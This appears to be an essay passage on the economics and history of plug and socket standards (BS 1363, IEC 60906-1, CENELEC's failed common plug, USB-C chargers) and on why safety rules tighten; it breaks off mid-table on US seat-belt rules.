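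Before the Second World War, most British sockets followed the BS 546 standard, which specified round-pin plugs in several sizes, including 2, 5 and 15 amps. In June 1942 a committee of electrical engineers began work for the government on how to wire post-war homes. It met 22 times and published its main report, *Post-War Building Study No. 11*, in January 1944. Wiring Matters' *The origin of the BS 1363 plug and socket-outlet system* (2006) quotes the report at length. The article's author, who worked for a company that makes British sockets, is very proud of the result, but the quotations make the committee's reasoning clear.

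The committee called the old sockets "wholly unsatisfactory from the standpoint of the convenience of the consumer". A typical 2-kilowatt electric fire drew about 9 amps at 230 volts, too much for a 5-amp socket, and the 15-amp plug was large and expensive, so people had begun using non-standard plugs. The committee also expected households to own many more small appliances, and wanted shutters over the contacts to protect children.

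Materials were scarce too, and the country expected to need a million new houses. Before the war, electricians usually ran a separate cable from the fuse box to each socket. The committee instead proposed a ring circuit, in which one cable leaves the fuse box, passes every socket and returns to the same fuse. Current can reach each socket from both directions, so a fairly thin cable can serve many sockets. The committee estimated a saving of about 25% over pre-war rules, including the saving from putting a fuse in only one of the two supply wires. In a 1957 pamphlet, the Ministry of Works said that rings needed 30% less cable.

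A ring circuit has a 30-amp fuse, so a faulty lamp could draw 20 amps through a cord made for 3 without blowing the fuse. The solution was to put another fuse in each plug, chosen to suit the cord. The new standard, BS 1363, came into use in 1947.

| | Pre-war system | System from 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plug** | BS 546: round pins, several sizes | BS 1363: flat pins, one size, up to 13 amps |
| **Wiring** | Usually one socket per fuse | Many sockets on one ring |
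| **Protection for the cord** | Plug size and the socket's own fuse | Fuse inside the plug |
| **Fuses for sockets in a three-bedroom house** | At least nine of 15 amps | One of 30 amps |

The figures in the last row come from the 1957 pamphlet, which assumed 15 sockets on the ring. Builders were slow to provide that many. *Socket Outlet Wiring for Houses* recommends at least 15, but describes a survey of 120 homes with ring circuits in which each home had only six to nine.

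Most of the committee at first favoured a 10-amp fused socket for plugs with round pins rather than flat ones, but the final decision, for a 13-amp socket and fused plugs, was unanimous. The committee left the detailed design to the manufacturers' association. It argued that the benefit of a single standard was "so great as to call for the subordination of individual preference". The committee gave a whole country the coordination that Farrell and Saloner's waiting firms lack.

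### Why the switch was possible

Britain's change shows that a country can leave an installed standard, even though millions of people already had wiring and appliances for the old plugs. The timing made switching unusually cheap. A million new houses with only six sockets each would need six million sockets whichever design the country chose. The main added burden of the new standard was the inconvenience of having two kinds of plug in use during the change.

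Britain also didn't need a single changeover day. The transition was slow because older houses could keep their round-pin sockets until somebody rewired them, an arrangement called grandfathering. British shops commonly sold appliances without a plug, so buyers could fit the one that matched their home, which made the plug a cheap gateway between the old and new sockets.

The new system has also become hard to leave. The copper shortage that encouraged it ended long ago, and engineers now argue about whether rings are worth keeping. Wiring Matters' *Back to the Forum* says that two ordinary circuits can take less time to install and use less cable than one ring, though the magazine's earlier article cites a 1994 study that found rings cheaper in commercial buildings. British rules allow both. But as long as millions of rings remain, a foreign plug without a fuse cannot safely replace the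 British one. To adopt one, Britain would have to change the wiring or put the fuse's protection somewhere else, such as in the socket.

Many countries that had adopted the old British plug did not switch to the new one. India and Nepal still use the 5-amp version, now known as type D. South Africa's traditional large plug, type M, is the 15-amp version. Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong did switch. By replacing its plug, Britain split a standard that had worked across much of its empire. A country that improves its rules alone can make them less compatible with its neighbours' rules.

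### The IEC's interrupted start

The US Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes differences in voltage and frequency to countries setting their own electrical standards when there were no international ones. That is true of the 1880s, but less so of household plugs, because the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already existed when toasters with light-bulb fittings appeared. Leading electrical engineers founded the IEC to agree on common terms and measurements, according to Büthe and Alshadafan's *The International Electrotechnical Commission*.

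The IEC began discussing plugs in 1934, when several countries already had their own designs, but the Second World War stopped the work. *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, says discussions resumed only in the 1950s, by which time most countries had built extensive infrastructure around their national systems. EVS says changing course would have meant replacing "billions of sockets and appliances". That figure is probably too high for the 1950s, when much of the world had no electricity at home, but the number was growing every year.

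Because of the delay, the IEC may have missed its best opportunity to get countries to adopt a common design. Britain had used the break in building to prepare a new standard, and had it ready when reconstruction began. Other countries had no international design to use when they rebuilt, and the IEC did not publish one until 1986.

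## Why no common plug was agreed

The IEC set up a working group on a worldwide plug in 1956 and published a design thirty years later, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. Bjorn Folcker, who chaired an IEC committee on the subject, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Plugging Into New Electrical Standard Is Tough*, "Everyone was in favor of the universal system, provided it was their own." Very few countries have adopted the IEC's plug. Western European countries also tried and failed to agree on a common plug in the 1990s.

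### The IEC's design

The IEC 60906-1 plug is flat and roughly hexagonal, and only slightly bigger than the plug on a European phone charger. It has two round pins, plus an earth pin for appliances that need one, and carries up to 16 amps at 250 volts. Its socket is recessed at least 10 mm, so even a child's finger can't touch the pins as they go in. SAFEhouse, a South African association of electrical suppliers, ranks it among the safest designs in the world.

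The IEC planned a separate plug, similar to the American one, for countries with a supply of about 125 volts, so its common plug was never meant for the whole world. Having two plugs would keep appliances out of sockets with the wrong voltage.

The IEC recommended the design to "any country in need of a new or replacement system" and did not ask anyone to remove working sockets. This would have suited Britain in 1944 but described few rich countries by 1986. Even so, the IEC's hopes shrank over time. The IEC (1986) wanted a system that many countries could accept "in the near future". In *Plugs and socket-outlets for domestic and similar general use* (2006), it admitted that reducing the variety "may take many years". In the second edition of the standard, the IEC (2009) changed the aim to acceptance "even if not in the near future", and noted that Spain and the United Kingdom prohibited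 the plug in homes.

### The countries that adopted it

Published lists of countries that have adopted the IEC standard disagree. The REFIT Platform's *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) names only South Africa and Brazil, while EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives South Africa and Paraguay as examples. Paraguay adopted the IEC text only in November 2022, as a voluntary standard, and there is little sign that builders there have started using it. Brazil altered the design, so a strict list would leave it out.

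South Africa had kept the large round-pin plug it took from Britain. In the early 1990s its standards bureau decided to adopt the IEC plug, hoping South Africa would be the first country in a worldwide system. Gianfranco Campetti, who chaired the bureau's plug committee, told TechCentral in 2014 that no manufacturer would pay for the new tooling. The wiring code made the new plug the preferred standard anyway. Since January 2018, each new socket point has had to include at least one socket of the new type, though it can also include old ones. Owners of existing buildings don't have to change anything.

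Campetti expected the old plug to disappear over 10 to 20 years or possibly longer, and by 2016 the standards bureau was talking of 10 to 50 years, as SouthAfrica.info (2016) reported. Appliance makers have been slow to fit the new plug, according to MyBroadband's *New South African plug standard is mandatory for new installations*. Meanwhile, South Africans have more types of plug to deal with than before. SAFEhouse counts nine standard configurations in legal use and another twelve for special circuits. Engineering News' *Adaptors can be a danger to the South African consumer* describes people plugging adapters into other adapters, which can start fires.

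Brazil had a more urgent reason to change. Lobo, a director of the national standards and measurement institute, Inmetro, told the Chamber of Deputies in *Padrão Brasileiro de Plugues e Tomadas* (2011) that Brazilians were using about 15 kinds of plug and socket, and that poor fits between them wasted energy and caused fires. Inmetro ruled out the American plug because it considered the thin flat blades unsafe at 220 volts, the supply voltage in more than half of Brazilian cities. In 2000 it required plugs and sockets to follow a standard based on the IEC's, and gave industry six years to adapt. It then postponed the change several times, and shops could sell appliances with the old plugs until July 2011.

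Inmetro estimated that households would spend R$3.17 billion on new sockets and adapters, or about R$17 (roughly €7 at the time) for each of Brazil's 190 million or so people. Inmetro had a policy to defend, but the figure was low for a good reason. In a typical home, 70 to 80% of the plugs had two round pins that fitted both the old sockets and the new ones. Most people needed an adapter or a new socket only when they bought something like a refrigerator or a microwave oven.

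Brazil's changes to the design, which the Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *IEC 60906-1* lists, look minor:

| | IEC design, as used in South Africa | Brazilian version |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum current** | 16 amps | 10 or 20 amps, with separate plugs |
| **Pin diameter** | 4.5 mm | 4.0 mm (10 amps) or 4.8 mm (20 amps) |
| **Insulating sleeves on the live and neutral pins** | Compulsory | Optional |
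| **Supply voltage** | 200–250 volts | 127 or 220 volts |

But a half-millimetre difference stops a South African plug from entering Brazil's 10-amp socket. Brazil also uses one socket for both of its voltages, so people can plug a 127-volt appliance into a 220-volt supply. Residents have to rely on a label on the socket, if there is one. The IEC advises against national variants because a plug made for one country might be dangerous in another country's sockets.

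South Africa and Brazil both ended up with a plug that works properly almost nowhere else. Campetti called the design "another unique South African plug" and saw no export advantage unless neighbouring countries adopted it. A country that moves first gets compatibility only if others follow, which is the problem that causes excess inertia. Brazil could still make its own system safer and more uniform without other countries, which had also been Britain's reason for changing in 1947.

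### Europe's failed attempt

CENELEC, the European electrical standards body that now helps run the EU's committee on AI standards, had 18 member countries in the 1990s, which used 20 plug systems between them. It first concluded that a common system wasn't worth the expense, which it estimated at $125 billion. The European Parliament encouraged it to reconsider, and CENELEC produced an improved version of the IEC's 1986 plug. To keep members from developing rival designs in the meantime, it froze national work on plugs.

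By May 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Nordic countries, France, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain were enthusiastic about the new plug. The British Standards Institution opposed it, as did plug makers in Britain, Germany and Belgium. The British side argued that the plug would be unsafe in some older sockets and would give other countries an advantage. David Dossett, who ran the British plug makers' association, said that its members would have to spend heavily to catch up with continental firms if round pins replaced Britain's rectangular ones. Denmark's standards board saw the change as an opportunity, because Danish factories could supply 320 million Europeans instead of 5.1 million Danes.

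The proposal for a common plug was voted down in October 1996. Some later accounts say the project collapsed in 1995, which is wrong, or at least premature. In Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Tim Eggar said on 13 March 1996 that CENELEC would "shortly" send a new proposal to national committees for a vote. CENELEC wouldn't disclose which countries had voted against it, but the loudest objections had come from Germany and Britain, according to Business Standard's *Plug Is Pulled On Current Eu Plans* (1996). Nick Glover, who represented British makers of radios and other electrical equipment, complained that a single European currency seemed easier to establish than a single plug.

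He was right about the currency. Twelve countries replaced their cash with euros within about two months in early 2002. Their governments could set one date for everybody, as Sweden had done when it switched to driving on the right, and cash was easier to replace than sockets, which are built into the walls of houses.

In December 1996 CENELEC's members voted to lift the freeze on national work, but the Commission still wanted a common plug. Its representative objected that rejecting one had breached the EU treaty's requirements on free movement of goods and free competition, and implied that the Commission would now consider a law. European Voice (1997), a newspaper covering EU politics, reported that by February 1997 officials were looking into both legislation and competition rules. A competition case would have required evidence that plug makers were working together to keep the existing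 systems. Nothing came of the threat, and twenty years later the EU still had no law specifying a type of household plug.

### High costs or protected markets?

People at the time attributed the failure either to conversion being too expensive or to plug makers wanting to protect their national markets. "Only the people who make plugs and sockets are holding this up," a Commission official told European Voice (1996). Officials said that CENELEC's technical experts had broadly agreed on a specification in October, but that its commercial side then blocked it.

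The positions taken in 1994 give the protection theory some support. Italy and Ireland favoured CENELEC's proposed two-pin plug, even though it would not have worked in their sockets. German plug makers opposed it, even though it was close enough to the German and French system for a British politician to call it suspicious. If inconvenience to households had decided the matter, Italy should have been against the plug and Germany in favour. Dossett also said openly that British firms feared falling behind their continental competitors.

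Critics put more weight on the vote itself. Some national delegations had said the plug was the wrong size, some wanted rules on the space between sockets, and others thought amateurs would have trouble fitting it. One expert argued that these objections were excuses, because real technical problems would have led everyone to the same complaint. But countries with 20 different systems could easily have different technical problems, so the variety of complaints is weak evidence. The accusers weren't neutral either. Simon Hossack, who called the rejection "protectionism pure and simple", had invented an adapter to ease Britain's move to a new plug. Glover's members wanted to put the same moulded plug on almost everything they sold in Europe.

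The plug makers' coalition, which represented 80% of the European industry, replied that a new system would not enlarge the market, so its members would not recover the cost of redesign and new tools "within a reasonable period of time". It also denied collusion, pointing out that its members competed with one another and with cheap imports from the Far East. The point about imports is fair. A foreign factory that can make German plugs can also make British ones, so national standards offered weak protection at best.

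South Africa's experience supports the argument about investment. Hardly any other country used the IEC plug, so South African manufacturers had little reason to fear many new foreign competitors, but the expense of tooling up for it was enough to make them refuse.

The two explanations fit together quite well. Plug makers would have had to pay for new tools early and then wait decades for large sales, while most of the savings would have gone to appliance makers and their customers. Plug makers also had representatives on the national committees that voted, and critics thought they had too much influence there. Their interests probably explain much of how the 1996 vote went, and the conversion cost explains why governments, which had no plugs to sell, declined to impose a common system afterwards.

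### The 2017 opinion

The EU reconsidered the question because of a letter from an Italian citizen who had moved to Britain and was impressed to find one plug for everything. The writer suggested that the whole EU adopt the IEC's design. The REFIT Platform, a panel that advised the Commission on improving EU law, considered the request and recommended against it on 21 September 2017.

The REFIT Platform estimated that a new common system would:

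- cost society €100 billion
- create 700,000 tons of electrical waste
- require old and new systems to coexist for more than 75 years.

The panel found no evident safety benefit in switching to a common plug, since it considered all the existing national systems safe. Switching might even have made people less safe for a while. One government expected more deaths and shocks during the transition, which would involve rewiring homes and retraining electricians. The panel preferred to spend money on catching unsafe products. Over ten years, national authorities had issued 18,909 alerts about unsafe goods through the EU's warning system, and about 1,000 of these concerned plugs or adapters.

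Sixteen governments contributed, and none called for a law imposing a single plug. One government, which had no strong opinion, made the best criticism of the analysis. It said the panel should have compared the expense with what manufacturers would save by no longer producing the same appliance with several plugs. It also thought that safety would improve in the long run as people used fewer adapters. The panel did not quantify either benefit or show how it arrived at the €100 billion.

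Its figure for waste, 700,000 tons over 75 years, is small per person. The EU had about 510 million people at the time, so it comes to less than 20 grams per person per year. Many of the old sockets would have worn out during those 75 years anyway.

The €100 billion comes to about €200 per person, nearly thirty times Inmetro's estimate for Brazil. The two figures measure different things, because Inmetro counted only what households would spend on sockets and adapters. But most Brazilian plugs already fitted the new sockets, and the gap shows how much the cost of a new standard depends on whether old equipment still works with it.

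### Illustration: what a common plug would have to be worth

A simple calculation illustrates why the 75-year wait matters so much, though it is not a forecast. It takes the panel's €100 billion as given, assumes the benefits last forever once they begin, and discounts the future at 3% a year, so that €103 next year counts the same as €100 today.

If Europe paid the whole cost at once and the benefits also began at once, they would have to be worth at least

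€100 billion × 0.03 = €3 billion a year.

If the benefits began only after 75 years, they would have to be about 9.2 (1.03⁷⁵) times as large to make up for the delay. The break-even figure would rise to about €27.5 billion a year.

In practice people would replace their sockets gradually. Spreading the €100 billion evenly over 75 years reduces its value today to about €40 billion, because most of the money would be spent decades from now. The benefits would then have to reach about €11 billion a year.

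| When Europe pays | When the benefits begin | Break-even benefit per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | €3 billion | €6 |
| At once | After 75 years | €27.5 billion | €54 |
| Evenly over 75 years | After 75 years | €11 billion | €21 |

A common plug could plausibly save each person €6 a year through cheaper appliances and fewer adapters. An annual benefit of €54, or even €21, is much harder to believe for a change that wouldn't make existing homes noticeably safer. However, the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1%, paying at once and waiting 75 years would require benefits of only about €2.1 billion a year.

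The assumption that nobody benefits for 75 years is also too pessimistic. If every converted socket produced its share of the benefit immediately, the break-even figure with gradual payment would fall back to about €3 billion. Some people would benefit early, such as travellers staying in new hotels. But an appliance maker can't drop the old plug while millions of its customers still have old sockets, and until it can, it has to make an extra version. Folcker's suggestion of putting the new sockets only into new and rewired buildings, over 30 years or more, would therefore have made the change cheaper but delayed much of the benefit. A new plug that also fits the old sockets would avoid this problem.

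## How partial harmonisation succeeded

When CENELEC's members rejected a single plug in 1996, many European appliances already had plugs that fitted several countries' sockets. Europe had also agreed on a common nominal voltage, and it later required most portable devices to use the same charging port. These are cases of partial harmonisation, in which countries standardise some features of a technology and leave others different. All were easier to achieve than a common wall plug, and some removed part of the reason for wanting one.

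### What a gateway does

Paul David, the historian of QWERTY, and Julie Ann Bunn introduced the idea of gateway technologies in a 1988 paper, defining them as allowing "the technical interconnection of system-components that would otherwise remain isolated". Their main example, both there and in the French version, *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), is the rotary converter, a machine that turned direct current into alternating current or the reverse. According to *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* (Berg, 1988), an inventor named Bradley patented it in 1887.

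At the time, American companies were fighting over which current to use. Alternating current was cheaper to send over long distances, but many customers already had direct-current motors. With a converter, a company could generate alternating current at one large station and change it to direct current near those customers, who kept their equipment. The converter worked equally well in both directions, but it mainly helped alternating current by making it much easier to adopt, and direct current lost most of the American supply industry between 1890 and 1910.

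A gateway can help to end a split between standards, as the lamp-socket adapters did, or make the split tolerable enough to last, as America's two-voltage supply did. *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) shows that converters can even make the market outcome worse.

Suppose that two countries each gain 10 if their products work together fully, and that each gains 3 from using its own design. The first country has already adopted its own design. Without an adapter, the second would gain 10 by switching to that design and 3 by keeping its own, so it switches. The first country then gains 13 and the second gains 10, for a total of 23.

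Now suppose that the second country can buy an adapter for 0.5 that provides 80% of the benefit of compatibility to both sides. If it keeps its own design, it gets 3 + 8 − 0.5 = 10.5, so it no longer switches. The first country gets 3 + 8 = 11, and the combined gain falls to 21.5. The result is very different if switching is expensive:

| Combined gain | Without an adapter | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|
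| Switching is free | 23 | 21.5 |
| Switching costs 20 | 6 | 21.5 |

In this example, an adapter does harm only if the second country would otherwise have switched. Wall plugs, which are expensive to replace, are much closer to the bottom row.

Choi (1993), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, modelled who pays for converters when a new technology arrives and many people already use an old one. A two-way converter benefits both groups, so each would like the other to buy it. If the old technology has enough users, the newcomers pay, even after they outnumber the old users. In Choi's simplest case, if the old users buy the converters, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone, because they ignore the half of the benefit that goes to others.

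Converters have the great advantage of not requiring agreement on a common design first. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that each side can keep the system it prefers, and no single party has to bear the full cost of switching. However, converters often work less well than a common standard. This matters most for connections in heavy use, such as a washing machine's power supply, and less for a plug adapter on a week's holiday.

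### One plug for several sockets

The Europlug is the small, flat plug with two round pins found on many phone chargers and lamps. Its pins are slightly flexible and lean towards each other, so they grip in sockets with slightly different hole sizes and spacing. According to the REFIT Platform, it fits sockets in most of Europe, but not in Britain, Ireland, Malta or Cyprus, and people use it in more than 135 countries. But it has no earth connection and carries only 2.5 amps, or about 575 watts at 230 volts, which is too little for a kettle.

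For heavier appliances, most of continental Europe uses the CEE 7/7 plug, which carries up to 16 amps. It has metal strips at the sides for the German socket's earth clips and a hole for the French socket's earth pin. A company can therefore sell a washing machine with the same plug in Germany and France, although the two countries' sockets still differ.

Both designs changed the plug and left the sockets alone. This was cheaper than replacing the sockets, because people replace appliances much more often than they rewire their homes. The new plugs were also useful right away, since nobody had to install new sockets first.

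However, a plug that fits is not always legal. Under British consumer law, shops cannot supply appliances with Europlugs, though most modern British shaver sockets accept them for very small loads. Manufacturers can also make sockets that accept several types of plug, with mixed results. The Italian citizen whose letter prompted the 2017 review complained that the "universal" sockets on sale in Italy were unstable and not very safe.

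The Europlug and CEE 7/7 probably weakened the case for a single European plug. By 1996 they already gave manufacturers access to most of the continent, so a new design would have helped mainly with the countries they didn't reach and with travel to and from those countries. Farrell and Saloner identified this drawback of gateways, although the expense of switching to a new plug was probably a bigger obstacle.

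Some governments still thought the partial approach could be extended. In the 2017 review, one proposed treating the German and French systems as a single group and connecting that group to the British system with one standard adapter in each direction. A working group of national authorities had already drafted a proposal for aligning the German and French systems.

### Common tests for different plugs

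The international standard IEC 60884 sets safety requirements and tests for household plugs and sockets but doesn't specify their shape. Its general part, IEC's *Plugs and socket-outlets for household and similar purposes* (2022), covers alternating-current systems above 50 and up to 440 volts, with currents of up to 32 amps. The shapes are in a separate 421-page catalogue of national systems, IEC (2015).

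Laboratories can therefore use the same methods on plugs that do not fit the same socket. They can check, for instance, how hot the contacts get under load or whether the insulation withstands a high voltage. The IEC includes the standard in its international certification scheme and provides a common form for the test report. A plug that passes the common tests may still have to meet extra national requirements, which the IEC publishes as departures from the standard.

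Common tests spare manufacturers from learning a new way to prove safety for every market. Countries can adopt them one at a time, without changing existing buildings, though the tests don't help a traveller whose plug doesn't fit the socket.

The IEC has extended this approach to adapters. The adapter part of its *Plugs and socket-outlets for household and similar purposes* (2017) added requirements for travel adapters and a mandatory warning about plugging one adapter into another.

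### A common voltage on paper

Most of continental Europe had a nominal supply of 220 volts in the 1980s, while Britain had 240. CENELEC's members agreed on 230 volts as the common value, but they allowed for different tolerances during the transition:

| | Old nominal voltage | Permitted range around 230 volts |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries on 220 volts** | 220 | −10% to +6%, or 207 to 243.8 volts |
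| **Britain, from January 1995** | 240 | −6% to +10%, or 216.2 to 253 volts |

Each range includes both 220 and 240 volts, so power companies could adopt the new nominal voltage without changing the voltage they supplied. Britain's previous rule had allowed 240 volts plus or minus 6%, for a maximum of 254.4 volts, so its upper limit fell by only 1.4 volts.

The change still helped appliance makers, who now had one voltage range to design for. A product that works safely from 207 to 253 volts can be sold in both Britain and continental Europe, although its performance will vary with the local supply. A simple heater rated at 2,000 watts at 230 volts produces about 1,830 watts at 220 volts and 2,180 at 240. Few people would notice the difference, and accepting it was far cheaper than adjusting every local supply at once.

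### How phones came to share a charger

In 2009, mobile phones in the EU used about 30 different charging systems. The European Commission persuaded the major phone companies to sign a voluntary agreement to adopt micro-USB as a common connector. The number of systems fell to three, and companies followed the agreement almost everywhere in the world, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

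But the agreement let a company keep its own connector if an adapter was available, and Apple kept its own. Farrell and Saloner had found that the sole supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion expensive. This is a reason to be wary of letting a firm control the gateway between its own technology and others', though it does not establish Apple's motive.

The agreement expired in 2014 after two renewals. In 2018 the industry offered a new one, which still let companies use their own connectors at the phone end of the cable. The Commission found this unsatisfactory, and some members of the European Parliament complained about "vetoes of strong market players".

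The European Commission proposed a law in September 2021. Its *Pulling the plug on consumer frustration and e-waste* (2021) reported that 38% of consumers had at least once been unable to charge a phone because the available chargers were incompatible. Consumers were spending about €2.4 billion a year on separately sold chargers, and the Commission expected its proposal to save them €250 million a year, roughly a tenth of that.

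The EU adopted its USB-C charging law in 2022. Phones, tablets, headphones, cameras and several other devices have needed a USB-C port since 28 December 2024 if they charge by cable, and laptops since 28 April 2026. Devices that draw more than 15 watts must also support a common fast-charging method.

Waiting had one benefit. USB-C did not exist in 2009, so a law passed then would probably have required micro-USB, a slower connector that fits only one way up. Much of the technology can still improve without a new port. For example, a 2022 revision of the fast-charging specification raised the maximum power through the same connector from 100 to 240 watts.

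### Why the charger was easier than the wall plug

The charger and the wall plug differed on almost everything that makes a standard hard to replace:

| | Phone charger | Wall plug |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement time** | A few years | Decades |
| **Makers** | A few large companies, with one major holdout | Many firms, often with influence on a national committee |
| **Legal authority** | EU law on radio equipment already covered phones | National wiring rules; the EU's main electrical safety law excludes household plugs |
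| **Installed base** | Cables and chargers that people can replace cheaply | Sockets in walls, with wiring to match |

How quickly people replaced their devices probably mattered most. Europeans bought about 420 million phones and other portable devices in 2020, nearly one for every person in the EU. The Commission could propose a transition of only 24 months because the law applied to new products, and people could keep using their old ones until they wore out.

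The 2009 agreement was possible because there were few makers, but this also meant that one company could leave a large gap in it. The EU needed legal authority to close that gap. Legal authority alone would not have been enough to harmonise wall plugs.

The charger also had the advantage of being a gateway. It converts the wall supply into low-voltage direct current, so a phone doesn't need to match the local plug, voltage or frequency. The EU could therefore standardise the port on the phone without changing the charger's plug, which still has to fit the local socket.

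In June 2026 the European Commission considered which products to add to the rule. Its *market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) found a case for including virtual-reality headsets, personal drones, most game controllers, and wearable devices such as smartwatches. Among models examined in 2023, 65% of the drones but only 6% of the wearables already had a USB-C port. Many watches are too small for a USB-C port, so the rule would apply to the charging pad instead.

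Wearables also show that a common connector doesn't always reduce waste. The Commission estimated that including them in the rule would save consumers €52 million a year and cost manufacturers €23 million, but would add 116 tonnes of electronic waste a year. Most wearables already come without a charger, so the rule would require changes to the products but prevent few unwanted chargers.

The Commission left out electric toothbrushes because moisture can short-circuit the closely spaced pins of a USB-C port. It also left out remote-controlled toys, whose safety standards require a charger in the box. In both cases, a common port would have conflicted with the product's own safety rules or needs.

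### Is the variety of plugs a failure?

The Estonian standards body EVS argues that the variety of plugs is "not a failure of international standardisation", because countries share the international requirements that matter, those for voltage, insulation and testing. A laptop in London and a hairdryer in Johannesburg rely on the same safety principles.

Standards bodies are judging their own work here, but they are right that plugs of different shapes can be equally safe. Someone who never travels or moves abroad loses little by having a national plug, but everyone else needs appliances that are safe and also fit the sockets in other countries.

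Manufacturers still have to fit appliances with different plugs for different markets and keep separate stocks. One government told the REFIT Platform that these appliances are "not free moving goods on the Common Market". Travellers have to buy adapters, and people who move abroad may use them for years, although adapters are meant to be temporary.

A bad adapter can undo some of the shared safety by leaving out the earth connection, or the fuse that British wiring relies on, even if the plug and socket each pass their tests. Oversight of adapters was also uneven. In 2017 the EU's main electrical safety law covered travel adapters with switching mechanisms or electronics, while the simplest ones came under general product safety law.

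Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of harmonisation as if they were one:

| | What people gain | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Common shape**, such as the USB-C port | Products physically connect | Charging speed and whether the device charges at all |
| **Common tests**, such as IEC 60884 | Results are comparable across designs | Plug shapes and extra national requirements |
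| **Common label**, such as "230 volts" | Buyers and makers have one description to work with | The actual voltage, within the permitted range |

Of these, common tests are closest to current proposals for countries to accept one another's AI evaluations. They are also the easiest to add to systems that already differ, because nobody has to rebuild anything. A common shape helps users more, but it usually requires either quickly replacing what is already there or choosing a design that fits it.

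Even a common connector shape may not be enough to make chargers interchangeable. In the study behind the Commission's 2026 report, over 60% of device owners had trouble at least once using a charger other than the one supplied. Some products have a USB-C port but do not follow the rest of the USB specification. From December 2028 the EU will require common chargers to carry a logo and show the power available at each port. Buyers will be able to rely on the logo only if authorities check that chargers carrying it meet the specification.

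## Why safety rules tend to tighten

Most countries' plugs have changed little since the 1950s, but the wiring rules have changed a great deal, usually by becoming stricter. American electricians now have to protect most rooms of a new house with a device that nobody sold before about 2000. *Going by the book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982), a study of unreasonable regulation, has a chapter called "The Regulatory Ratchet". People use the phrase for three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

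### What "ratchet" can mean

| Claim | Example | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements get stricter** | A circuit breaker has to react to a weaker fault than before | Officials relax the required level for the same kind of product |
| **Scope widens** | A rule for bedrooms comes to cover kitchens | A rule stops applying to people or places that it used to cover |
| **Rules multiply** | A code adds a second safety device and keeps the first | Over some period, officials repeal more rules than they adopt |

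These tests apply to the claim that rules never loosen. The weaker claim, that they rarely loosen, would be refuted only if, across many rules and years, loosening were about as common as tightening.

The number of rules is the hardest of these to interpret. *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025) records that the 2026 edition of the American wiring code moved its energy management rules from one article to another. The edition also began reorganising the text for a new layout in 2029. The number of articles can therefore change without changing what electricians have to do.

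Politicians still measure regulation by counting rules. In 2017 President Trump ordered US agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one. President Biden revoked the order when he took office in 2021. *The Impossibility of Legislative Regulatory Reform* cites this as a sign of how briefly presidential reforms of this kind last. Even while such an order was in force, an agency could comply by repealing two trivial rules and adopting a very demanding one.

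### Accidents and blame

Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that the US Congress passes too few laws against future harms, because its procedures and the incentives of legislators and industry make such laws hard to pass. Landmark laws tend to come after a crisis, as they did in finance. Gould and Van Loo also point out that statutes tend to lose their effect over time, even if no one repeals them.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs describes how the US government quickly took on new powers over the economy during the world wars and the Great Depression. It gave up some of them afterwards, but remained larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. Higgs counts only this lasting excess as a ratchet. Suppose a safety code would have gained ten requirements in a decade anyway. If a disaster adds eight more and legislators later drop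 five of those, the ratchet accounts for three of the thirteen new requirements.

Higgs thought the retreat was incomplete partly because new agencies and legal precedents survived, but mostly because living through wartime controls had changed people's beliefs and made later controls easier to accept. Higgs also argued that governments in a crisis prefer policies whose costs are hard to see, such as drafting soldiers instead of raising taxes to pay them properly. Safety rules have the same attraction, since a government spends almost nothing when it requires a $200 device in every new house. But a house fire is a far smaller shock than a world war, and changes in belief are hard to separate from other causes of government growth, so Higgs's work is more useful for defining a ratchet than for showing that safety rules have one.

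Officials also have personal reasons to prefer strictness. If an official rejects the $200 device and a family then dies in a fire that it might have prevented, journalists will want to know who rejected it. If the official approves the device and it turns out to be useless, thousands of people pay slightly too much for a house and never find out. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, explains that those people rarely fight back because organising them would cost far more than any one of them could gain from repeal, and few have any reason to learn what the rule costs.

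Lee goes further, saying that regulators' own rewards depend "little, if at all" on whether a rule works. That is too cynical. On Lee's account, officials would have no reason to withdraw a rule for being ineffective, yet American road safety officials tried to do that in 1981.

### Who defends an existing rule

A rule creates its own supporters. Among them, Lee lists the people who benefit from the rule, the lawyers and advisers who help them benefit, and the businesses that supply what it requires. American grocers, for example, lobby against cuts to food stamps. A company that makes a compulsory safety device has an even more direct interest, because repeal could eliminate most of its market.

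Firms that already comply may defend a rule too. If a manufacturer has paid for new tooling, repeal would let rivals undercut it by leaving out the safety feature. This mechanism is less reliable, because an industry that has not yet spent much on compliance may prefer to save the money.

Rules can also create problems that lead to more rules. Lee's main example begins with American wage controls in the Second World War. Employers who couldn't offer higher pay competed for workers by offering health insurance, which the government left untaxed. With income tax at 20%, a worker saved $600 if the employer bought a $3,000 policy and cut wages by the same amount. People insured through their jobs lost their cover when they stopped working, which gave campaigners an argument for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The story is plausible, but all of Lee's cases come from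 health care, where governments pay many of the bills, whereas wiring codes involve no such spending.

### Repeal needs its own procedure

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation began requiring seat belts in all new cars. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", meaning airbags and automatic belts, which protect people without any effort on their part. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's opinion on the dispute that followed, counted about 60 official notices on the subject. The main changes were these:

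| Year | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | The department required seat belts | Tighter |
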